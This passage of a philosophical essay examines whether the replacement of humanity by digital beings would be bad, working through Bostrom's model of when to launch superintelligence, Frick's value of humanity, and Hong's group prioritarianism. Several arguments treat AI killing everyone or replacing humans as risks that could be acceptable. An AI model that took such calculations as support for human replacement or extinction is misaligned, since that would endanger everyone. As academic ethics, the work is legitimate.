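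People have also made sacrifices for empires and religions that we may feel no duty to continue. A defender of this argument has to explain which past goals still bind us and for how long. People who fought for their descendants' freedom are an especially hard case, because those descendants might use that freedom to decide not to have children. Past sacrifices have also already benefited many generations, so they would not have been pointless if humanity ended now, though they might have achieved less than people had hoped.

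### How long the protection lasts

Claims based on the interests of people now alive end when those people die, unless some claims survive death. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, so a replacement that began then wouldn't kill them, leave them childless or interrupt their work.

Children born in the meantime would have claims of their own. They could object to being killed. Like any generation, they could also object to being the last, but only if they wanted or needed another to follow. If the people alive in a hundred years preferred digital successors, nobody living then would have a complaint.

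On this basis, humanity's survival is secure only if every generation wants human successors. Even if each generation had a 99% chance of wanting them, the chance of 100 generations in a row wanting them would be only about 37%.

Humanity could also end with very few people minding. If each generation were half the size of the one before, about 8 million people would be left after ten generations. If only that last generation suffered from being the last, and each person in it lost 10 units, the total loss would be about 80 million units, compared with 80 billion if the present generation were the last and lost as much per person. Earlier generations might mind the decline too, but as Scheffler recognises, the fact that humanity will end in the very distant future doesn't usually make us despair.

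Bostrom describes how the arrival of new people could postpone a decision about advanced AI indefinitely. If the people in charge would always benefit from waiting a few decades, a new group with its own reasons to wait may have taken over by the time those decades have passed. Repeated delays could protect humanity from replacement in the same way, but only if each new group also preferred to wait.

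### When the living would gain

In some cases, the interests of the living count in favour of ending humanity. In Parfit's example, people live for a thousand years but have no children. If each year of life is worth one unit, each person's total would rise from 80 units to 1,000. The 8 billion people now alive would gain 7,360 billion units, whereas the next generation in Human Future would have only 800 billion. If there would be only one more generation, even a total utilitarian would choose the long lives.

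If 8 billion people each lived for a thousand years and were the last humans, they would have 8,000 billion years of life in total, the same as a steady population of 8 billion made up of many generations with shorter lives. But there would be no human history after that. Parfit thinks that ending human history would probably be very bad because our successors might achieve a great deal over millions or billions of years. He also thinks they could prevent most human suffering, which is his answer to pessimists who believe it would be wrong to have more children. However, digital beings who followed the long-lived humans might achieve just as much.

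Jonathan Glover's thought experiment about an infertility pill raises the same issue without involving longer lives. The pill gives every existing person the best life available to them but leaves them unable to have children. In Roberts's version, existing people each have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill. If many of them refuse, existing people each have a wellbeing of 8, but a very large number of additional people come to exist with a wellbeing of 10.

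According to Roberts, McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse. Since taking it would be better for everyone alive, he infers that it must be worse because of the people who would never exist, who matter for their own sakes. Happy digital beings would matter in the same way, so this reason wouldn't count against taking the pill if enough of them came afterwards.

Roberts instead applies a condition related to her loss distinction thesis: an outcome can be worse than another only if someone who exists in it would have been better off in some available outcome. If everyone takes the pill, everyone who ever exists is at 10, so that outcome can't be the worse one. If many refuse, each existing person is two units worse off. This, together with her principle for comparing a smaller population with a larger one, implies that refusing the pill makes things worse. Her restricted neutrality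 therefore doesn't favor humanity's survival when living people would be better off without successors.

Roberts also raises a problem for McMahan. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, it may be bad even when human survival would make things much worse for many people. And if the reason to refuse the pill is strong enough to outweigh any benefit to the living, it could also require them to make enormous sacrifices.

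Scheffler's argument makes the pill harder to imagine. If people's lives would seem much less worthwhile without successors, the pill would have to make up for that loss as well as provide its other benefits. It might do so by making people stop caring about the future, which many of us would not regard as an improvement, even if it left us happier.

### A gamble for longer lives

Advanced AI might give people now alive a chance of a much longer life, but also a risk of immediate death. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left without it. If the AI works as intended, they will have 1,000 years, and if it doesn't, everyone will die at once. If the probability of death is *p*, the expected number of years left with AI is 1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 96%.

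In the running case, losing the gamble would leave people at 40, the same level as in Violent Replacement. Winning would bring them to 1,040. With a 90% chance of death, their expected level would be 140, compared with 80 in Human Future. So a view that condemns killing everyone could still favour a 90% chance of it if the same people had a 10% chance of a large enough gain.

Counting future humans makes the gamble less attractive, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Suppose that each later generation has 10 billion people at 80, and that they come to exist unless the gamble fails. The table gives the highest risk at which the gamble increases expected total well-being.

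| Later human generations | Highest risk at which the gamble increases the total |
| --- | --- |
| None counted | 96% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 9% |

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* recounts Bostrom's older argument that a civilisation spreading through space could support more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people now. The essay objects that this argument was about a specific kind of risk. This matters for replacement because if AI systems killed everyone but then created vast numbers of happy digital beings, a total utilitarian might not regret the loss of the human future.

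### Bostrom's model

Bostrom analyses a gamble of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that appeared by February 2026. In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 if it is launched successfully. He gets the second figure by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. In this model, launching superintelligence immediately increases life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

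The high threshold depends on a very large gain. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be only 33%. In the working paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

Bostrom restricts the analysis to existing people and sets aside what he calls "arcane" issues, including digital minds with moral status. The paper therefore doesn't address whether conscious AI systems would be acceptable successors. If everyone died, the model's result would be the same whether the AI systems had wonderful lives or no lives at all.

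People may be able to reduce the risk by waiting, although some of them will die in the meantime. Write *m*₀ for the yearly rate of death before superintelligence, *m*₁ for the rate afterwards and *r* for the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. It follows from Bostrom's equations that, if the starting risk is high enough to make waiting worthwhile, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

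(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, this takes 9.4 years. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, and the rest would then face a 19% chance of dying at the launch. Faster safety progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk. If the risk fell by 50% a year, the best time to launch would be when it reached about 3%.

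These are some of the best waiting times that Bostrom calculates, with and without a 3% yearly discount on future years of life:

| Starting risk | Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | None | Launch immediately | Launch immediately |
| 50% | None | Launch immediately | Never launch |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
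| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 95% | 10% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that safety work will go fastest just after researchers have built a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. He finds that it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving development underground, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

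### Discounting and risk aversion

The 96% threshold depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Some people care less about years further away. With a constant yearly rate of death *m* and a discount rate *d*, the discounted value of a person's remaining life is 1/(*m* + *d*). At a 3% discount rate, an expected 40 years have a discounted value of about 18 years and an expected 1,000 have a discounted value of about 32, so the acceptable risk falls to about 44%.

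Risk aversion has a smaller effect. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Using a figure from health economics, he gives each extra year less weight the more years a person already has. A life twice as long is then worth only about 1.67 times as much, so the coin toss is a bad bet. But a life 25 times as long is still worth nearly 11 times as much, which makes a 91% risk of death acceptable.

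The table applies these adjustments to the choice between 40 and 1,000 years.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| All years count equally | 96% |
| Years after success are twice as good | 98% |
| Risk aversion | 91% |
| 3% discount | 44% |
| 3% discount, and years after success are twice as good | 72% |
| 3% discount and risk aversion | 35% |

Someone could be more cautious than this without making a mistake. They might think that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, partly because old age now usually involves illness and loss. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value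 their lives, but not that they would risk them for another thousand years.

A more serious omission is outcomes worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that AI could let a few powerful people dominate everyone else permanently. If failure left each person with a future as bad as the 1,000-year life would be good, the acceptable risk would fall from 96% to 48%, even without discounting or risk aversion.

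None of these adjustments gives weight to future humans. A cautious person might refuse the gamble, but only to protect their own life. If safety work later reduced the risk to 1%, almost nobody would have a self-interested reason to refuse, although humanity would still have a 1% chance of ending.

### Preferences and consent

Critics of Bostrom's paper object that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. One commenter points out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agrees, but says the second wish belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. His paper does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents might want to delay the launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want to hurry it for their parents' sake. He thinks these effects may roughly cancel out.

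This reply covers only concern for people who already exist. Haggstrom says the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. He expects that most ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000. If he is right, the gamble could be bad for living people by their own standards at risks far below 96%. But a person who looked forward to digital successors might find the gamble more attractive, since failure would not disappoint their hopes for the future.

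Another commenter argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they could have risked everything for a small chance of immortality. If ten generations in a row took a gamble with a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving all ten. Bostrom replies to such criticisms that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of what matters. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so working out its implications is useful.

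Haggstrom's other main objection is that the paper says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to banning superintelligence, but that its developers should at least have the support of a solid majority. The paper's analysis doesn't settle who should decide. When a commenter complains that the surgery analogy leaves out what the patient wants, Bostrom answers that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

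Consent would be hard to get because people have different amounts to lose. At a 3% discount rate, someone who expects to live another 10 years would gain from the gamble at any risk below about 76%. For someone who expects another 70 years, the limit is about 30%. At a risk of 50%, the older person therefore has a reason to vote for the launch and the younger person to vote against it. Bostrom points out that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since old, sick or poor people tend to have less to lose.

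A majority vote wouldn't remove the complaints of those who voted against. If someone has a right not to be killed, other people can't waive it for them in order to live longer themselves. Similarly, others can't consent to surgery for a patient who refuses it, even if it would increase the patient's life expectancy. Governments already impose small risks on people without asking each of them, as when they build roads, but this precedent is much less convincing when the risk is a large chance of killing everyone.

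Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that would die. A 96% chance of killing everyone is then as bad in expectation as certainly killing 96% of people and giving the remaining 4% long lives. The second is much harder to accept, even though it guarantees survivors who could have children and continue the human line.

Unanimous consent would remove the objection that the gamble violated anyone's rights. It would not necessarily make the gamble good for the people who agreed to it, because they might have misunderstood the risks. It would also leave out the children who would be born without the gamble. On a view that counts only the interests of the living, those children matter only if the people voting care whether they exist.

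## Adding the value of humanity or of groups

Someone who thinks the next human generation matters whatever the voters want needs a reason other than the interests of living people. The Strong Narrow Telic Principle rules out such a reason, because it implies that Gentle Replacement can't be worse than Human Future, however valuable humanity is. The Weak Narrow Principle describes only one way an outcome can be worse, so someone who accepts it can add that the end of humanity makes an outcome worse in another way.

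But this also leaves room for other values. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) points out that people with a weak view can deal with the non-identity problem by counting higher total or average well-being as an improvement. For the same reason, they can count replacing humans with digital beings as an improvement.

Suppose that humanity's survival has a fixed value, measured in units of well-being. If new lives count in full, this value must exceed 799.2 trillion units, the well-being in about 10 trillion good human lives, for Human Future to be better than Gentle Replacement. If new lives count for nothing, any positive value is enough, and any value over 8 billion units also makes Human Future better than Sweetened Replacement. So a defender of humanity needs to count the value of humanity but not the value of happy new lives.

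### Frick on the final value of humanity

Johann Frick denies that we have reason to create happy people for their own sake. But in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has **final value**, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because of what it does for anyone. He compares it to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and holds that someone who responds properly to the value of such things will be disposed to help them survive.

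On this view, humanity's special features include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. We can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it, so valuing humanity need not mean wanting a larger population. Frick uses this point to answer an objection about timing. If the only reason to avoid extinction were to have more happy people, it would be no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer history. Frick thinks there is reason to make humanity last longer but not to make it more numerous at any one time.

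If digital beings are not part of humanity, the value of humanity gives a reason to prefer Human Future to both Gentle Replacement and Empty Ending. It also provides a basis for distinguishing humans from digital beings, which the narrow principles could not. Neither the next human generation nor the digital beings exist at the time of choice, but humanity does.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping something valuable even when one could replace it with something more valuable. One may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of one's special relation to it. Someone with this attitude could admit that a digital civilisation would be better than a human one and still want to keep the human one. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel distinguishes "existential", "attitudinal" and "object-affecting" explanations of this bias, and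 argues that the object-affecting explanation can solve problems with the other two. Object-affecting conservatism resembles a person-affecting view applied to valuable things. However, once a digital civilisation existed, the same bias would also favour keeping it.

As Beard and Kaczmarek describe Frick's view, extinction is wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole, not because of its effect on any individual. His addition is therefore not person-affecting in the usual sense. They note that it conflicts with Scanlon's restriction that impersonal values are not themselves grounds for rejecting a moral principle. One can still add humanity's value to a person-affecting view about what we owe to individuals, but one has to give up the claim that whatever is bad must be bad for someone.

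### What "humanity" means

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that Frick's reasoning depends on an unclear term. Frick says that valuing something doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. This "something" can't be humanity, because if humanity is all human beings taken together, there is only one of it. The claim makes more sense about individual humans, but then we could respect their value without creating more of them, and humanity would die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this.

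She illustrates the problem with the Great Sphinx of Giza. We can want the Sphinx to last without wanting a second one. Humanity is more like a forest, because individual humans die. Protecting a forest requires planting new trees as the old ones die, but it doesn't require planting other forests.

The comparison may support Frick's view as much as it undermines it, because someone who values a forest has a reason to replace dead trees but not to plant the trees closer together. Frick wants to say roughly the same about people. He would have to accept that valuing humanity sometimes gives us a reason to create people, though not for their own sake. He would also have to say how many people are enough to keep humanity going. If 10 million were enough, his argument would give no reason to prefer a world with 10 billion humans to one with 10 million humans and 99.9 billion digital beings.

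Finneron-Burns considers two broad definitions of humanity. One is the species *Homo sapiens*, which becomes extinct when its last member dies. The other is a set of capacities and achievements, such as reason, culture and science, together with flourishing. She tests the definitions with three scenarios in which humans survive and a fourth in which uploaded minds or conscious AI systems take over everything humans do.

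| Scenario | The species | Capacities, achievements and flourishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tiny population survives but can't rebuild | Continues | Probably ends |
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Continues | Ends |
| Every human life is wretched | Continues | Ends |
| Uploads or AI systems replace humans | Ends | Continues |

The first three scenarios make it hard to explain the value of humanity by the species alone. Finneron-Burns thinks that if humans lost their intelligence and culture, they would not really differ from other animals, and that most people who think human extinction would be uniquely bad would not be satisfied if only such humans survived.

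The fourth scenario makes the second definition a poor defence against replacement. Digital beings could have every capacity on Frick's list. If humanity consists of those capacities, Gentle Replacement continues humanity with better lives. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom, who defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth and sees no reason why the biological species should coincide with what we value. She suggests that people who think this way should perhaps worry less about delaying human extinction and more about ensuring that something continues these achievements afterwards, which could include building conscious superintelligence.

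She combines the two in her own definition of humanity, which is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". By this definition, humanity ends in all four scenarios, including the one in which machines can do everything that humans can. She adds that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

This definition gives the defender of a human future the right boundary, but it doesn't explain why crossing it would be bad. Finneron-Burns recognises that someone who insists on human bodies has to explain why they are so important. She appeals to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it makes no difference whether humans or robots do science, but it may still matter to us that humans do it, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

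If the reason is that humans matter to *us*, it is a form of partiality towards one's own species, and it may have no force for people who feel as much kinship with digital beings. Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial in this way, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Someone could instead claim that human bodies have value whether or not anybody cares about them, but that claim needs its own defence.

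This definition has trouble with descendants who evolved into a new species, as in Sauchelli's example. Finneron-Burns presumes that most people who study existential risk would see nothing especially bad in such a change. If those descendants still have "human bodies", the definition needs a limit on how much a body can change before it stops being human. If they don't, the change would count as the end of humanity, even though few people would regard it as a disaster.

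### Weighing humanity against well-being

Whatever humanity is, its survival can conflict with the good of individual humans. Finneron-Burns gives the example of cuts in consumption to prevent catastrophic climate change. If the cuts had to be severe enough to cause real suffering, people would suffer for the sake of the species, and she is unsure whether humanity's value could justify this.

In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) uses this kind of conflict to argue against Frick and others who think humanity's survival has a value beyond the welfare of future people. Fanciullo imagines a future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then changes the lives one at a time until every life is just barely worth living. At the start, extinction seems better than survival, and at the end survival seems better. If humanity has extra value, survival could become better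 than extinction while the bad in people's lives still outweighs the good.

In the running case, suppose humanity's survival is worth 10 billion units, a little more than Human Future needs to beat Sweetened Replacement. If all 10 billion members of the next generation had a welfare of −0.9, their misery would total 9 billion units, so Human Future would still be better than Empty Ending even though nobody in the new generation had a life worth living. The problem is far worse if new lives count in full and humanity's value has to outweigh the digital beings' happiness. Survival would then be better than Empty Ending even if each future human had a welfare of −79,900, which is about a thousand times as far below zero as a good human life is above it.

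Frick's answer to such cases is that the reason to preserve humanity is a reason to preserve it in a flourishing state, and that bad enough lives would outweigh or cancel that reason. Fanciullo argues that such restrictions are arbitrary. If humanity's value disappeared as soon as the bad in people's lives outweighed the good, a tiny change to one life among billions could wipe out all of it.

The value could instead fade gradually as people's lives got worse, reaching zero when the good and bad in them balanced, which would avoid the sudden jump. But the more closely humanity's value depends on how well its members live, the harder it is to explain why digital beings with much better lives don't have at least as much value of the same kind.

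Fanciullo prefers the view that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. This avoids the conflict, but it won't help someone who wants to preserve a human future, because it favours Gentle Replacement if digital lives count.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong tries to justify keeping humans by appealing only to well-being. He assumes that nothing else makes a world better and that we ought to do whatever has the best consequences. He doesn't think these assumptions are obviously right, but he wants people who accept them to be able to join "Team Humanity" too.

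His theory, **group prioritarianism**, applies to groups what prioritarians believe about individuals. The more well-being a group already has, the less an extra unit for that group improves the world. He supports this with examples such as a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live at 5 units of well-being a year each, while the mall would give 1,000 humans 1 extra unit a year each and wipe out the polar bears. The mall produces more well-being, but many people think building it would be worse. Hong thinks fairness to groups can explain this judgment without treating biodiversity as a separate value.

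Let *H* be the total well-being of humans and *D* the total well-being of digital beings. The value of a world containing both groups is

*g*(*H*) + *g*(*D*),

where *g* is a concave function, one that keeps rising but by less and less. Suppose *g* is the square root, humans get *x*% of all resources, and digital beings turn resources into well-being 1,000 times as efficiently. The best split is the one that maximises

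√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)).

At the maximum, moving a little more to either group makes no difference. This happens when digital beings have 1,000 times the humans' share, so humans get about 0.1% and digital beings get the other 99.9%. If digital beings were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, which matches the split Shulman and Bostrom suggested.

If *g* is the natural logarithm instead, an equal split is best. The digital beings' 1,000-fold efficiency adds the same amount to their score whatever their share, so it gives no reason to move resources towards them.

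The table applies these two functions and three others to the resources that support the next generation in the running case.

| Function *g* | Human share | Future humans | Digital beings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm | 50% | 5 billion | 50 billion |
| Fourth root | 9.1% | 909 million | 90.9 billion |
| Square root | 0.1% | 10 million | 99.9 billion |
| Power of three-quarters | 0.0000001% | 10 | Almost 100 billion |
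| Total well-being (no curve) | 0% | 0 | 100 billion |

Hong describes his theory as a family of views that differ in their choice of *g*. That choice determines how a view distinguishes between 5 billion humans and ten, who would hardly count as humanity surviving.

These calculations also start both groups at zero. In the running case, people alive now already contribute 640 billion units to the human total. If we count these units, future humans get nothing under the square-root function, so Gentle Replacement is better than any division of resources between the two groups. Under the logarithm, future humans get 10% instead of 50%. If the 100 billion people of the past averaged more than 1.6 units each, future humans would get nothing under the logarithm either.

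Hong can't easily ignore past well-being. He accepts that whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He regards this as an advantage, because it explains why we might owe reparations to a group whose members are no longer badly off. But it also implies that the well-being humanity has already had weakens the case for giving it more.

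The problem would shrink if there were many more resources to divide. With the square root, future humans get a share if the available resources could support more than 1,000 times as much human well-being as humans have already had. This could be true of the resources of the whole universe, as Hong imagines, but not if there are only enough for one more generation.

### Populations with different groups

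The formula on its own gives a strong reason to create digital beings. If we measure in billions of units and use the square root, Human Future scores about 38 and Gentle Replacement about 920. Hong prevents this comparison by adding the **Strong Group-Affecting Principle**, under which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. He wants to be "in favor of making groups happy, but neutral about making happy groups".

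He also needs the principle to avoid an absurd result about oppression. Suppose a single group has 1,000 units of well-being, so its score, using the square root, is about 31.6. Then people oppress everyone who is bald, just enough to make bald people a separate group. If the bald people have 499 units and the rest have 500, the total score rises to about 44.7. The principle prevents the change from counting as an improvement, since the two populations contain different groups.

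It also prevents the oppression from making things worse, a kind of consequence Hong calls "unsavory". A Weak Group-Affecting Principle, under which the good of groups is only one consideration, could avoid this. The oppression could then be worse overall because it lowers total well-being, but Gentle Replacement could also be better overall because it raises total well-being. The weak narrow view faced the same difficulty, so Hong keeps the strong principle.

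Everyone now alive is human, so every outcome in the running case includes the human group, but only some include digital beings. In the table, Shared Future is an outcome in which future humans and digital beings divide the available resources in the best proportion.

| Outcomes compared | Groups | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Future and Empty Ending | Humans only in both | Human Future is better |
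| Gentle Replacement and Violent Replacement | Both groups in both | Violent Replacement is worse |
| Gentle Replacement and Shared Future | Both groups in both | Shared Future is better if the best human share is above zero |
| Human Future and any outcome with digital beings | Different | Incomparable |
| Empty Ending and Violent Replacement | Different | Incomparable |

The first verdict improves on the narrow principles, which could not rank Human Future above Empty Ending. But Hong's theory doesn't rank Human Future above Gentle Replacement or even Violent Replacement. In a footnote, Hong acknowledges that a world with only humans is incomparable with one where humans and digital beings live together, and with one where digital beings have replaced humans. The two worlds with digital beings are comparable with each other, and Hong's case against replacement is that replacing humans is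 worse than living alongside them.

This may be enough in practice if people can always choose Shared Future. Gentle Replacement would then be worse than an available alternative, so a consequentialist would have reason not to choose it. Human Future and Shared Future would both remain acceptable. But if digital beings could not safely live alongside humans, the only choice might be between Human Future and Gentle Replacement, and the theory would give no reason to prefer either.

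The theory is person-affecting only by analogy. Shared Future is better for humanity as a group, but it need not be better than Gentle Replacement for any individual, because its future humans would never have existed in Gentle Replacement. People who accept the narrow telic principle would have to give it up to accept the theory. Someone who objects to treating individuals as containers for well-being might also object to valuing future humans for what they add to their group's total.

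### Which groups count

If each individual is a separate group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If everyone belongs to one group, it becomes total utilitarianism or whatever other theory one uses to measure a group's welfare. Prioritarianism and total utilitarianism both favour replacing humans, so Hong's theory protects humans only if the groups are of the right kind.

Hong suggests that a division between groups matters if it helps explain large differences in well-being. The division between humans and digital beings passes this test, since digital beings are better off because of what they are. He doesn't think the test covers every case. A linguistic minority may count as a separate group even if its members live as well as everyone else, and so might humans living among AI systems that are no better off than they are.

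But many other divisions could pass the test. If digital beings came in 99 very different kinds and each counted as a group, humans would get 1% of resources under the logarithm instead of half. If humans counted as 200 nations and digital beings as a single group, humans would get 99.5%. Hong considers a version of the replacement argument in which each new set of ten digital beings forms a new group, and regards it as largely irrelevant because we would have to treat each set completely differently to make it a group. But engineers might create a smaller number of distinct kinds just by designing their minds differently.

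Hong doesn't claim to have a complete theory of groups. He thinks we must develop one partly from our judgments about who should get what, as David Lewis used judgments about what would have happened to decide which possible worlds are most similar to ours. For example, we can reject "everyone with exactly as much well-being as Bob" as a group because benefiting people is obviously no better merely because they belong to it. This is a reasonable way to rule out silly groups, but if we treat humans as a separate group because we already think they should get a share, the theory can't give much independent support to that judgment.

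Another of Hong's cases involves a few very well-off people and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If *g* levels off sharply enough, it can be better to add one mediocre life to the small group than to double the well-being of everyone in the large one. Neither the square root nor the logarithm has this result, because with both, doubling the larger total always adds more. Hong considers giving less weight to sheer numbers when measuring group welfare, but he also considers accepting the result, since he thinks humans might otherwise have to give everything to insects.

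How we divide beings into groups also depends on how we define humanity. Someone who defines it by its capacities and achievements could include digital beings in the human group if they inherited human languages, sciences and traditions. Gentle Replacement would then involve only one group, and *g* would no longer give any reason to reserve resources for biological humans.
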